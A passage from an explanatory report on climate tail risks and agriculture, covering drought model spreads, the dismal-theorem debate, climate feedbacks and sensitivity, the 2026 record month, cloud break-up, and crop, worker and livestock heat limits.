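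The method also avoids a common way of exaggerating the worst case by taking the results for all regions from the same model, so that the pattern is at least physically consistent. A map that combined the driest result for Iowa from one model, the driest for Ukraine from another and the driest for Punjab from a third would show a pattern that no model produces and that the real climate may be unable to produce. Bevacqua and colleagues calculate that picking the extreme result at each location would have widened the range between best and worst cases by 80 to 290 per cent, depending on the hazard.

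These results are not yet a forecast of failed harvests. Nobody has checked whether the processes that make the ten models so dry are realistic, and Bevacqua and colleagues call for such checks. Ten models out of 42 does not mean a 24 per cent probability, because the models are just the ones that research centres happened to build, and many share the same errors. A few more independent models could extend the range, and the real climate could turn out better or worse than all of them.

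Dry soil also does not always mean a lost crop. The measure leaves out irrigation and covers the whole year and the full depth of the soil, while a crop depends mostly on the water its roots can reach during the growing season. A drought frequency of 70 per cent would mean that most years were like the dry years of the past. That is closer to a permanent change of climate than to a series of shocks, and farmers would have some time to change crops. An average of local frequencies also does not show how often several breadbaskets would be dry in the same year.

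Even so, the usual crop simulations may never have included the driest climates that existing models produce at 2 °C. Many crop modellers, including Jägermeyr and colleagues, get their climate data from a project called ISIMIP, which uses a small selection of climate models. Bevacqua and colleagues think this selection probably omits the best and worst cases.

The gap is probably smaller for heat. When Bevacqua and colleagues ranked models by the hottest days in low-income countries, the worst model at 2 °C only reached the average for 3 °C. At a given level of global warming, local temperatures vary less than soil moisture, which also depends on winds, clouds and plants. Limiting global warming would therefore limit heat damage to crops fairly reliably, but drought damage less so.

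### Planning without a probability

Kemp and colleagues describe climate damage as deeply uncertain, meaning that nobody knows the probabilities, the exact chain of causes or the full range of outcomes. The usual way to assess a risk is to multiply its probability by its harm, which requires knowing the probability. When it is unknown, analysts are tempted to leave the risk out, which has the same effect as setting its probability to zero.

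The IPCC classes such risks as low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes. Their probability is low or poorly known, and their effects could be severe. Examples include the collapse of an ice sheet and warming well above the expected range. The category draws attention to these risks, but it does not distinguish a one in twenty chance from a one in a million chance.

Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, points out that "extremely unlikely", in the IPCC's vocabulary, means a probability of 0 to 5 per cent. Most of the risks that people insure against, such as a car crash or an early death in a given year, are extremely unlikely in this sense. Quiggin estimates that around half or more of the expected loss of welfare from climate change comes from the tail. In a hypothetical case with a 95 per cent chance of losing 2 per cent of income and a 5 per cent chance of losing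 40 per cent, the likely outcome adds 1.9 percentage points to the expected loss and the unlikely one adds 2.

Scientific habits also discourage attention to unlikely outcomes. Shepherd (2019), in *Storyline approach to the construction of regional climate change information*, argues that climate scientists' insistence on confidence makes false alarms less likely but missed warnings more likely. A false alarm may be the worse mistake in a journal article, but a missed warning could be far worse for a government deciding how much grain to store.

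One alternative is the storyline, which Shepherd and colleagues define as a physically self-consistent unfolding of past events or of plausible future ones. Researchers who build a storyline do not assign it a probability. They ask what would have to happen, in what order, and whether it is physically possible. One example from Shepherd and colleagues is a flood in the Swiss Alps in October 2011. A cold front brought heavy snow, and two days later a warm front arrived with a long band of very moist air. Runoff from the rain and melting snow caused mudflows that blocked a road and a tunnel. Researchers can simulate such an event in a warmer climate, in which the air would carry more moisture towards the same mountains.

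Storylines are useful for stress tests, in which planners assume that the event happens and look for what fails. Shepherd and colleagues describe one for the upper Colorado River's water supply. Researchers and water managers started with three simulations of the future climate and added possible side effects to each. The "hotter and drier" version, for example, also had wildfires, beetle infestations and dust on the snow. They then ran a model of the water system with and without a proposed legal change to water allocation. The UK Climate Resilience Programme's *High impact scenarios and storylines* project aimed to give planners a standard set of unlikely but severe climates, including combinations of extremes.

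New York's experience shows the value and limits of such exercises. Reports from 1995 onwards described how a hurricane would flood the city's transport system and named the places most at risk. The city nevertheless opened a new subway station at South Ferry in 2009, at a cost of about $550 million, without substantial flood defences. Hurricane Sandy flooded it three years later. But the transit authority had learned from the simulated floods which tunnels were likely to fill, and its staff removed the signalling equipment before the storm. Most of the subway was running again within a week, and Shepherd and colleagues suggest that it could otherwise have taken a month.

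A government could test its food supply in the same way. It might assume a repeat of the 1988 drought in the United States, a poor wheat harvest in Russia and a round of export bans, then work out which importing countries would run short. The exercise would reveal the same weak points however likely such a year is.

But the frequency does matter when the government decides how much to spend. Storylines aren't enough to set that amount, and they can also mislead, because each added detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. Some decision rules don't use probabilities. Kemp and colleagues mention the minimax rule, which favours the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Its weakness is that the choice depends on the worst outcome that somebody thought to include.

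### The average of the worst outcomes

When analysts have a probability distribution, they can measure its tail directly. Banks and insurers use two measures. Value-at-risk is the loss that a company will exceed in only a small share of cases, such as 1 per cent. Expected shortfall is the average loss in those cases, so it can distinguish between risks that have the same value-at-risk. For example, two crops could each have a 1 per cent chance of a loss above 10 per cent, but the average loss in those cases might be 12 per cent for one crop and 40 per cent for the other.

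Li, Kitsios and colleagues (2025) applied both measures to wheat in *A Bayesian Ensemble Projection of Climate Change and Technological Impacts on Future Crop Yields*. They estimated how harvests in 40 countries had responded to temperature and improving technology between 1961 and 2018, then projected world production under 100 paths of greenhouse gas concentrations. In the worst 1 per cent of outcomes for the 2090s, projected production was on average about 28 per cent higher than in 2018 on the path with the lowest concentrations, and 17 per cent higher on the path with the highest.

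Even in the bad tail, the harvest is therefore larger than today's, because the projection assumes continued technical progress. But Li and colleagues note that world population may grow by about 36 per cent over the same period. Wheat per person would then fall by 6 per cent in the tail of the lowest path and by 14 per cent in the tail of the highest, which are serious losses but far from a collapse.

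The reliability of this result depends on the assumed shape of the tail. After accounting for temperature and previous harvests, Li and colleagues treat shocks in different countries as independent, so a good shock in one country tends to offset a bad one in another. A drought that covers several countries violates that assumption. They also assume that the shocks follow a normal distribution, in which extremes are very rare. For Australian wheat, the range that should have contained 95 per cent of past years contained about 91 per cent, and most of the years outside it were severe droughts. The method was therefore least accurate in the kind of year that a measure of tail risk is meant to capture. Its only climate variable is temperature, and like other projections it reports averages over a decade, which hide short failures.

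### What makes a tail fat?

In a fat-tailed distribution, probability falls slowly as values become more extreme. Two curves that look similar in the middle can have very different tails. The table compares a normal curve with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 to a lognormal curve with a median of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.33 on the logarithmic scale. The numbers could represent degrees of warming, but the curves are illustrations, not estimates of climate sensitivity.

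| | Normal curve | Lognormal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Middle half of outcomes | 2.3 to 3.7 | 2.4 to 3.7 |
| Chance of more than 4.5 | 6.7% | 11% |
| Chance of more than 6 | 0.13% | 1.8% |
| Chance of more than 8 | 0.00003% | 0.15% |

A researcher with a few dozen observations would struggle to tell these curves apart, since nearly all the observations would fall where the two are similar. But an outcome above 6 is about 13 times as likely on the lognormal curve as on the other, and an outcome above 8 is about 5,000 times as likely.

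Economists disagree on what counts as a fat tail. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman calls a tail fat if its probability shrinks more slowly than an exponential curve, a definition that includes the lognormal distribution. Others reserve the term for power laws, in which doubling the size of an event always divides its probability by the same number. If that number is 8, for example, a loss of 40 is one eighth as likely as a loss of 20, and a loss of 80 is one eighth as likely as one of 40.

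### The dismal theorem

The best-known argument that fat tails should dominate climate policy is the dismal theorem, from Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. It starts from a standard assumption in economics, that an extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. In the usual formula,

value of an extra unit = C^(−η)

where C is consumption, with today's level set to 1, and η measures risk aversion. If η is 2, halving consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable. At 1 per cent of today's consumption, an extra unit is worth 10,000 times as much as it is now.

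Weitzman asks how much people should give up today to guarantee one extra unit of consumption about two centuries from now. The answer depends on the average of C^(−η) over all possible futures, where C is future consumption. Suppose the logarithm of future consumption is normally distributed. The average would be finite if economists knew the width of that distribution, but they have to estimate it from limited observations and allow for the chance that it is much greater than their estimate. Combining the possible widths produces a distribution with a power-law tail. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount makes the distribution normal.

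The theorem depends on how two quantities change with the size of a disaster, x, measured as the fall in the logarithm of consumption. The probability of a disaster shrinks roughly as x^(−m), where m is larger when there is more data. The value of an extra unit of consumption grows as e^(ηx), where η measures risk aversion. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so larger disasters contribute more and more to the average value of an extra unit, which is therefore infinite. This requires that the spread of the probability distribution is unknown, that data are finite, that people remain risk-averse however poor they become, and that no prior knowledge puts a firm limit on the damage.

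The infinity comes from futures in which consumption falls far below the level at which everyone would starve. If m is 10 and η is 2, the product of probability and value falls until consumption is below 1 per cent of today's, and then rises without limit.

Weitzman therefore adds a floor to consumption, below which civilisation ends, and links it to how much society would pay to avoid that end. For an individual, studies of risky jobs and similar choices suggest a value of life of about 100 times yearly consumption. Such a person would want 1 per cent more consumption to accept an extra one in 10,000 chance of death. Weitzman considers a figure of 1,000 for civilisation as a whole. With that figure and a risk aversion of 2, a society would give up 83 per cent of its consumption to remove a 0.5 per cent chance of its own end, compared with 33 per cent if the figure were 100. The floor makes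 the answer finite, but it still depends heavily on this figure, which nobody can measure.

Weitzman does not recommend spending such sums. In practice, the theorem means that economists who ignore the tail should have to explain why it doesn't matter. Weitzman mainly criticises how economic models of climate change handle high temperatures. They use a simple formula that fits the estimated damage at 2 or 3 °C and extend it to higher temperatures. Two such formulas, 1/(1 + aT²) and e^(−bT²), give the share of consumption that remains after a warming of T. If both are set to give a 3 per cent loss at 3 °C, the losses are 26 and 29 per cent at 10 °C, and 58 and 74 per cent at 20 °C. No evidence favours either formula at those temperatures.

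Crop projections for high warming also rely on extrapolation. Hultgren and colleagues' estimate of a 6 per cent loss of harvest per degree of warming is based on weather that farmers have already experienced. Applying that rate to 6 °C gives a loss of 36 per cent, but nobody knows whether losses stay proportional to warming that far.

### The replies

William Nordhaus, who built one of the first economic models of climate change, accepts that tails can matter a great deal but thinks Weitzman's theorem needs very strong assumptions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he first objects to the idea that the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit. Suppose it would cost $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might destroy all consumption. Under Weitzman's formula without a floor, society should pay even if the chance of a collision were far smaller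 than one in a trillion, whereas real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them costs too much.

Nordhaus also shows that a fat tail is not enough to produce an infinite result. In a simpler version of the model, the probability of very low consumption follows a power law with exponent k, and the average value of an extra unit of consumption is infinite only if risk aversion is at least 1 + k. To estimate k, Nordhaus looked at changes in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output per person fell by at least 15 per cent in 11 per cent of the periods, and by more than half in 1.1 per cent. Most estimates of k were between about 2.3 and 4.5. If k is 3, risk aversion would have to be at least 4 for an infinite result, twice the value Weitzman uses.

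This is good evidence that economic disasters are frequent, but weaker evidence about a global one. A single country in crisis can import food and receive aid, and its people can leave, but the world as a whole has none of these options. The data also contain very few extreme cases, and the observations at the far end of Nordhaus's tail all come from Liberia.

The two economists also disagree about temperature. Weitzman averaged the upper limits from 22 studies of climate sensitivity, added an allowance for carbon released by warming itself, and estimated a 5 per cent chance of more than 10 °C within about two centuries. Weitzman called these numbers "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". Nordhaus replies that averaging upper limits is a mistake, because it gives an imprecise study as much weight as a precise one and ignores that combining independent studies narrows the range. Nordhaus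 also uses ancient temperatures and carbon dioxide levels from an Antarctic ice core to argue that climate sensitivity can't be above about 12 °C. But a limit on temperature doesn't limit the damage, because, as Weitzman had already pointed out, the harm from such warming would be almost completely uncertain even if anything hotter were physically impossible.

Pindyck (2011), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, limits the value of an extra unit of consumption, which makes the average finite even with a fat tail. With such a limit, a thin-tailed distribution can sometimes justify more spending on emissions cuts than a fat-tailed one. Suppose every outcome above 6 in the earlier table is equally terrible. The lognormal curve puts 1.8 per cent of outcomes there, compared with 2.3 per cent for a normal curve with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The normal curve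 has the thinner tail but gives the higher total chance of disaster, which matters more than how far the tail extends once outcomes can't get any worse.

The economist Millner shows that even if each person places a limited value on survival, some standard ways of combining individual preferences still make a catastrophe infinitely bad for society. Millner proposes a different rule, drawn from the ethics of population size, that gives catastrophes less weight.

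Another objection, a physical one, comes from Bauman's post *Climate change fat tails my paper with Gerard Roe*. The ocean can absorb an enormous amount of heat, so very high warming would take a long time to develop. If the most extreme temperatures arrive only after many centuries, people have longer to adapt or change course, and economic models that ignore the delay exaggerate the importance of the tail.

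### What remains for decisions about food

These objections rule out the infinite result, but much of Weitzman's case does not depend on it. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, said he was more committed to "the simple basic ideas" than to the particular mathematics, and argued that unlikely disasters would almost certainly have a large influence on any sound economic analysis. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, takes a similar position, concluding that tail events need careful analysis and that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis stops working.

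For food, the average loss is a poor guide to the harm even without a fat tail. A certain loss of 4 per cent of the world's food has the same average as a 10 per cent chance of losing 40 per cent. The certain loss would leave about 2,900 of the current 3,016 kilocalories per person per day, which would raise prices and make poor households hungrier. A 40 per cent loss would leave about 1,800, less than an emergency ration per person even if people shared the food perfectly. A study that reported only average yields would give the same result for both cases.

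Nordhaus suggests a practical test for how much the tail matters. A city writing building rules for an earthquake zone might first plan for the worst earthquake in a hundred years and keep buildings 100 metres from the fault. It then repeats the calculation for earthquakes that come once in a thousand years, once in ten thousand, and so on. If the safe distance soon levels off, rarer earthquakes don't change the decision. If it keeps growing, the decision depends on how rare an earthquake the city chooses to plan for, which it can't determine by calculation.

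The same test would work for a grain reserve. Officials could work out how much to store for the worst harvest in 20 years, then in 100, then in 500. The amount has a limit, because a harvest can't lose more than the whole crop, but it could rise well past what they can afford to store, especially if a shortfall lasts several years. Beyond that point, they would do better to look at other measures, such as plans to divert animal feed to people, which cost little until they are needed.

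Nordhaus also objects that the dismal theorem contains no policies. This matters because a very large expected loss is a reason to act only if some action would reduce it. The size of a grain reserve should therefore depend heavily on smaller, more likely shortages in which the reserve would determine whether people eat, and not at all on a disaster that nobody could prevent or soften, however terrible.

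## How could warming turn out much higher than expected, and could farming cope?

Hausfather (2026), in *My new NYT op-ed on climate change risk*, estimates that current policies would warm the planet by about 2.9 °C by 2100 but could lead to 4 °C. Hausfather, a climate scientist at the research group Berkeley Earth, attributes the gap to two uncertainties. Land and oceans may absorb less of the carbon that people emit, and the fast feedbacks in water vapour, ice and clouds may amplify warming more than expected. Fast feedbacks that are stronger than expected would raise warming more than feedbacks weaker by the same amount would lower it.

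### Why the errors are lopsided

Without feedbacks, each watt per square metre of forcing would warm the surface by about 0.3 °C, so the 4 watts from doubled carbon dioxide would cause a warming, ΔT₀, of about 1.2 °C. Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, add feedbacks by assuming that each degree of warming brings a further C watts per square metre. The final warming, ΔT, then has to satisfy

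ΔT = λ₀ × (ΔR + C × ΔT)

where ΔR is the original forcing and λ₀ is the 0.3 °C per watt. The product λ₀ × ΔR is ΔT₀. Writing f for λ₀ × C and collecting the terms in ΔT gives

ΔT = ΔT₀ / (1 − f)

For each degree of warming, feedbacks add another f degrees, where f is the feedback factor. If f is 0.5, the first 1.2 °C causes another 0.6 °C, which causes another 0.3 °C, and so on, for a total of 2.4 °C.

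| Feedback factor f | Warming from doubled carbon dioxide |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4 °C |
| 0.6 | 3.0 °C |
| 0.7 | 4.0 °C |
| 0.75 | 4.8 °C |

Suppose the best estimate of f is 0.6, give or take 0.15. If f is 0.45, the warming is 2.2 °C, or 0.8 °C less than expected. If f is 0.75, the warming is 4.8 °C, or 1.8 °C more than expected. At f = 1, the rounds would never shrink and the formula would give infinite warming, which Roe and Baker call unphysical.

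They concluded that better knowledge of the feedbacks would do little to rule out high sensitivities. Hannart and colleagues (2009) replied that under the same assumptions, narrowing the range of f narrows the range of warming almost in proportion. Both claims are correct, but the first concerns the chance of high warming and the second concerns the width of the range. If f averages 0.65 and its standard deviation is halved from 0.2 to 0.1, the middle two thirds of outcomes narrow from 2.2–8.0 °C to 2.7–4.8 °C. But the chance of a sensitivity between 4.5 and 8 °C stays at about 18 per cent, because most of the probability removed from above 8 °C moves into that range. Roe and Armour (2011) later found that making the distribution symmetrical would require implausibly large changes to the evidence.

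### The fast feedbacks, one by one

The IPCC's most recent feedback estimates come from Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021), in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*. For each degree of warming, the planet radiates an extra 3.2 watts per square metre to space, and feedbacks cancel part of this. Dividing the strength of each feedback by 3.2 gives its contribution to f.

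| Feedback | Watts per square metre per °C | Very likely range | Contribution to f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water vapour and lapse rate | +1.30 | +1.1 to +1.5 | 0.40 |
| Clouds | +0.42 | −0.10 to +0.94 | 0.13 |
| Snow and ice | +0.35 | +0.10 to +0.60 | 0.11 |
| Vegetation, and gases other than carbon dioxide | −0.01 | −0.27 to +0.25 | 0.00 |

Water vapour is the strongest feedback, because air can hold about 7 per cent more of it for each degree of warming. Changes in the lapse rate, which is how quickly air cools with height, offset some of this warming. In the tropics, rising moist air carries heat upwards, so the upper air warms more than the surface and loses heat to space more easily. In climate models, water vapour contributes roughly +1.8 and the lapse rate roughly −0.5. Scientists usually combine the two because models with a stronger water vapour feedback also tend to have a stronger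 lapse-rate feedback, so the sum is much better known than either part.

Losing snow and sea ice warms the planet less than the difference in reflectivity between ice and ocean suggests, because clouds and the rest of the atmosphere already block much of the sunlight on its way down or back up. The effect also weakens in a much hotter climate, which has less snow and ice left to lose.

Clouds are the hardest feedback to estimate because they both reflect sunlight and trap heat. As the planet warms, high clouds rise but stay at about the same temperature, so they don't radiate more heat to space even though the surface below them does (+0.22). Low clouds over the subtropical oceans thin out and let more sunlight through (+0.20). The spreading tops of tropical storm clouds probably shrink, which lets more heat escape (−0.15). Smaller changes elsewhere bring the total to +0.42, and Forster and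 colleagues put the chance that clouds dampen warming overall at less than 10 per cent.

Together the feedbacks give an f of 0.64 and a sensitivity of about 3.4 °C. If only the cloud estimate changed, the sensitivity would be 2.3 °C at the bottom of the cloud range and 6.1 °C at the top.

### How likely is a very high sensitivity?

Evidence from past climates makes a climate sensitivity as high as 6 °C hard to believe. In *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020) combined evidence from individual feedbacks, warming since the nineteenth century, and much older climates. The best evidence against high values comes from the last ice age. Scientists know roughly how much less carbon dioxide the air held then and how much sunlight the ice sheets reflected. If the sensitivity were above 4.5 °C, the planet should have been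 colder than it was. The study found about a two-thirds probability that the sensitivity lies between 2.6 and 3.9 °C. When Sherwood and colleagues varied their assumptions, this range stayed within 2.3 to 4.5 °C.

The warming measured since the nineteenth century rules out low climate sensitivities more firmly than high ones. One reason is that aerosols have offset part of the effect of greenhouse gases. Forster and colleagues estimate the offset at 1.1 watts per square metre, but it could be as high as 1.7. In that case, the total forcing from human activity would have been about 2.1 watts instead of 2.7, and the climate would have to be more sensitive to have warmed as much as it did. Another reason is that feedbacks, especially from clouds, will probably amplify warming more as the pattern of ocean warming changes over the coming decades.

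The IPCC gives climate sensitivity a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C and a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C. Kemp and colleagues state an 18 per cent chance that sensitivity exceeds 4.5 °C, which doesn't fit these ranges. The ranges are usually read as leaving about a 17 per cent chance of exceeding 4 °C and a 5 per cent chance of exceeding 5 °C, so the chance of exceeding 4.5 °C must be below 17 per cent. Fitting a lognormal curve to the ranges gives about 9 per cent. A figure near 18 per cent would match only the widest range in the tests by Sherwood and colleagues.

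A 9 per cent chance is still large for something this harmful, and the figure is uncertain. Forster and colleagues have only medium confidence in the upper limit of 5 °C and say that higher values can't be ruled out. In most models, sensitivity also increases as the climate warms, because the water vapour and cloud feedbacks strengthen by more than the ice feedback weakens. If sensitivity is 3 °C for the first doubling of carbon dioxide, it could therefore be somewhat higher for the second.

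*The risk of a hothouse Earth trajectory* (Ripple, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) mentions a sensitivity of about 8 °C. This is a different quantity, which includes the slow retreat of ice sheets and the spread of vegetation onto land they once covered. Ice sheets take thousands of years to adjust fully, so the figure has little bearing on harvests in this century or the next.

### Is the warming speeding up?

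The planet now takes in more energy than it radiates, and the difference has been growing. Forster and colleagues put the gap at 0.50 watts per square metre for 1971–2006 and 0.79 for 2006–2018, and satellites have since recorded higher values. Ripple and colleagues note that the share of sunlight the planet reflects also recently reached a record low. Other researchers have tentatively linked this to a loss of low clouds.

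There are two main explanations. One is that governments have cut air pollution and ships have switched to cleaner fuel, leaving fewer aerosol particles to reflect sunlight and brighten clouds. Losing this cooling effect, which had masked some of the warming, could add up to about 0.5 °C, according to Ripple and colleagues, but it can happen only once. The other is that warming itself is reducing low cloud faster than expected. In that case, f is higher than the central estimate, and every future tonne of carbon dioxide will do more harm. The two effects are difficult to separate because both make low clouds thinner or scarcer over the same oceans.

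Some recent evidence tentatively supports the worse explanation. A preprint by Gyuleva and three other climate scientists, which Connor quotes in *Just when you thought it couldn't get worse* (2026), compares climate models with satellite trends in reflected sunlight and outgoing heat. Models that warm more quickly matched these trends better. The satellite record covers only about 25 years, so natural swings in cloudiness could explain some of the match. This result is a reason to give the upper half of the IPCC's range more weight, but it doesn't outweigh the evidence from the ice age.

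Surface temperatures have been rising faster as well, though estimates of the rate depend heavily on the period chosen. The planet warmed by roughly 0.2 °C per decade in the late twentieth century. Space Daily's *The danger now is not only that the planet is warming* (2026) reports that Foster and Rahmstorf found a rate of about 0.35 °C per decade since 2015, after removing the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the sun. Removing these effects makes their result more convincing than a trend drawn through the raw data. Sinclair (2026), in *Big if True*, quotes a paper that found 0.40 °C per decade for 2011–2025, but warns that this period follows a spell of slow warming and includes the large El Niño of 2015–16. Over the past thirty years, long enough for such swings to mostly cancel out, the rate has been about 0.28 °C per decade.

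The speed of warming matters almost as much to farmers as the final temperature. Going from today's 1.4 °C of warming to 3 °C would take eighty years at 0.2 °C per decade, but less than fifty at 0.34 °C. At the faster rate, breeders would have time for perhaps five generations of new varieties instead of eight.

### The first month above 2 °C

November 2026 was the first month on record to average more than 2 °C above the late nineteenth century, according to preliminary data from the EU's Copernicus climate service. The Korea Herald's *World crosses 2C warming threshold in November* (2026), an AFP report, gives the figure as 2.05 °C. The previous record was 1.78 °C, in December 2023. Other research groups had not yet published their figures in early December. Hausfather (2026) points out in *The first month above 2C* that datasets have recently differed by as much as 0.1 °C, so some may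 put the month slightly below 2 °C.

An El Niño releases heat stored in the ocean, and the 2026 event is on course to be the strongest since measurements began. Hausfather now puts the long-term warming trend at about 1.5 °C, and November was about 0.6 °C above it. During earlier large El Niños, temperatures peaked at 0.35 to 0.45 °C above the trend. The trend was at 1.14 °C when the El Niño of early 2016 peaked, and an equally strong event today would bring temperatures to only about 1.9 °C.

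The Paris Agreement's target of staying well below 2 °C refers to an average over decades, so this one month does not mean the world has missed it. The IPCC averages over twenty years, and by that measure warming is 1.4 to 1.5 °C. One hot month is also weak evidence about climate sensitivity, because a planet with a sensitivity of either 3 °C or 4.5 °C could have produced it, given this trend and this El Niño. Mongabay's *'Crazy' November record heat was so far above normal* (2026) reports that climate models hadn't projected such a level for another eight years, but projections that average many model runs smooth out El Niño peaks.

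November 2026 does give a preview of later average temperatures. The first month above 1 °C came 21 years before the twenty-year average reached that level, and the gap for 1.5 °C looks likely to be 10 to 12 years. If recent rates continue, Hausfather expects the average to pass 2 °C between 2043 and 2047. A month as warm as November 2026 would then be ordinary, and a strong El Niño would push the warmest months to about 2.5 °C. Farmers will have to deal with those peaks long before the average reaches 2.5 °C.

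### Could the low clouds disappear?

The most extreme fast feedback in the scientific literature involves stratocumulus clouds, low, unbroken sheets that cover about a fifth of the tropical and subtropical oceans and reflect much of the incoming sunlight. Schneider, Kaul and Pressel (2019) found in *Possible climate transitions from breakup of stratocumulus decks under greenhouse warming* that these sheets could break up suddenly.

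A stratocumulus sheet lasts because its top loses heat to the air and space above. The chilled air sinks and stirs the layer beneath, which brings moisture up from the sea to the cloud. More carbon dioxide and water vapour overhead send more heat back down, so the cloud top cools less and the stirring weakens. A warmer sea also evaporates more water, which makes the turbulence inside the cloud more vigorous and pulls in dry air from above. Beyond some point, moisture from the sea no longer replaces what the cloud loses. The sheet then breaks into scattered puffs, the dark ocean absorbs more sunlight, and the extra warmth stops the sheet from forming again.

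In the simulations, the clouds broke up at about 1,200 parts per million of carbon dioxide. This warmed the planet by about 8 °C, on top of the warming from the gas itself. The clouds returned only after carbon dioxide had fallen far below that level.

Global climate models can't test this directly, because the turbulence that maintains the clouds is much smaller than a model's grid squares. Schneider and colleagues simulated the turbulence in detail, but only for a patch of cloud a few kilometres across. They represented the rest of the tropics with simple equations and scaled up the result to estimate the global effect. In reality, winds and ocean currents would change too. When they let the large-scale sinking of air over the subtropics weaken, as it probably would in a warmer climate, the threshold rose to a higher CO2 concentration. The mechanism is physically sound, but the figures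 of 1,200 parts per million and 8 °C are much less certain.

Carbon dioxide could approach the threshold by the end of the century, as Kemp and colleagues note, but only in the highest emissions scenarios. The concentration was 422.5 parts per million in 2024, and at 2.5 parts per million a year it would take about three centuries to reach 1,200. With a climate sensitivity of 3 °C, that concentration would eventually warm the planet by about 6.3 °C even without cloud break-up. Moderate emissions would therefore not lead to catastrophe through cloud break-up, but it could turn a world that was already 6 °C warmer into one that was 14 °C warmer, where farming would be impossible on most of today's cropland.

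### Crops, workers and animals at 4 to 6 °C

Warming of 4 °C is much easier to reach. In a summary posted on social media, Hausfather puts the chance of passing 4 °C by 2150 at about 30 per cent on the current path, and the chance of passing 5 °C at 6 per cent. Warming of 6 °C or more would require very high emissions, a very sensitive climate or several centuries. Even under the highest commonly used scenario, warming by 2100 would probably be between 3 and 6 °C, although Ripple and colleagues quote a median of 9.6 °C for 2300.

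Land warms about one and a half times as fast as the planet overall. At 6 °C of global warming, Iowa would be nearly 7 °C hotter than now, or about as hot as Oklahoma and Arkansas are today. In Oklahoma, where summers are dry, the main crop is winter wheat, which yields 2 to 3 tonnes per hectare. Arkansas farmers irrigate most of their maize and harvest 11 to 12 tonnes per hectare, nearly as much as farmers in Iowa. The comparison suggests that the American Midwest would still grow food at 6 °C, but how much would depend more on water than on heat.

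Temperatures high enough to kill crops are rare even in hot countries. In reviews of experiments by Porter and Gawith (1999) on wheat and by Sánchez, Rasmussen and Porter (2014) on maize and rice, the lethal limits were about 47 °C for wheat, 46 °C for maize and 43 °C for rice. Crops fail to produce grain at much lower temperatures, because heat around flowering makes the pollen sterile. The limit at that stage is about 31 °C for wheat and 37 °C for maize and rice, and a few days above it can ruin the harvest of an otherwise healthy crop. Farmers can avoid some of the danger by sowing earlier or by growing the crop in winter, as Indian wheat farmers already do, but at 5 or 6 °C of warming the cool season in places like India would be short.

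Kemp and colleagues cite a study of the main maize regions in which the yearly chance of losing more than 10 per cent of production rises from 7 per cent at 2 °C of warming to 86 per cent at 4 °C, where losses that large would be normal.

Farmers in hotter places have no equivalent of Oklahoma to learn from. Only 0.8 per cent of the world's land, mostly in the Sahara, now has an average annual temperature above 29 °C, and about 30 million people live there. Under a scenario with fairly high emissions and rapid population growth, Kemp and colleagues estimate that 2 billion people would live in such heat by about 2070; no population that large has ever fed itself in such a climate.

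Farm workers may reach their heat limits before crops do. Sweating stops cooling the body when the air is too hot and humid. The wet-bulb temperature, the lowest temperature that evaporation can reach, measures this combination of heat and humidity. Sherwood and Huber (2010), in *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress*, argued that nobody could survive more than a few hours at a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C, even resting in the shade. They found that parts of the world would start to reach it at about 7 °C of global warming, and most places where people now live would at 11 to 12 °C. Later laboratory tests put the danger point several degrees lower, even for healthy young adults.

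Heavy work becomes impossible much earlier. *Heat stress on agricultural workers exacerbates crop impacts of climate change* (De Lima et al., 2021) projected that a further 3 °C of warming would cut the capacity for farm work by 30 to 50 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa and South-East Asia. Using tractors with cooled cabs or working at night would solve much of the problem. But a farmer who weeds one hectare of maize by hand cannot afford such a tractor, and cannot get by after losing half the working day.

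Livestock suffer in similar ways. Cattle and poultry eat less when they are hot, so they produce less milk, meat and eggs, and they become less fertile. Pigs barely sweat, which makes it harder for them to cool down. Large indoor farms can pay to cool their animals, but herders on dry rangeland can't, and they would also have less grass and water. Herders who lose their animals lose their savings as well as their food. Livestock losses matter less for the world's calorie supply, because animals eat far more calories from crops than they provide as food.

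### New land in the north

Warming would also open up land that is now too cold for crops. King, Altdorff and colleagues (2018), in *Northward shift of the agricultural climate zone under 21st-century global climate change*, calculated how much of the boreal region, the belt of northern forest across Canada, Scandinavia and Russia, would be warm enough for small cereals such as barley. Under high emissions, the share rises from 32 per cent today to 76 per cent by 2099. If this enormous area were all good farmland, it could make up for a great deal of damage further south.

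Much of the land in the far north would be poor for farming even if the climate became warm enough. Glaciers scraped the soil off large parts of northern Canada and left bare rock. Needles from conifer forests have made many of the remaining soils acidic and poor in nutrients, and much of the flat land is waterlogged peat. Farmers can improve such soils with lime, drainage and fertiliser, as the Finns have done, but this takes decades and a lot of money.

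Warming would lengthen the growing season in the far north, but it would not add sunlight. Long summer days there let a single crop grow well, but the weeks that warming adds in autumn are much darker. At 60 degrees north, the latitude of Helsinki, late October has less than ten hours of daylight and about a quarter of the solar energy of midsummer, so mild weather then would help little in filling grain. Farmers there would still be unable to harvest twice a year, as farmers in southern China and much of Brazil commonly do.

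### How many people could the harvest feed?

Some food would certainly still grow with 6 °C of warming. Farmers already cope with a far wider range of climates than global warming would create, from the edge of the Arctic to the edge of the Sahara. Plants as a whole flourished in past periods more than 10 °C warmer than now. It is harder to know whether enough would grow to feed ten billion people.

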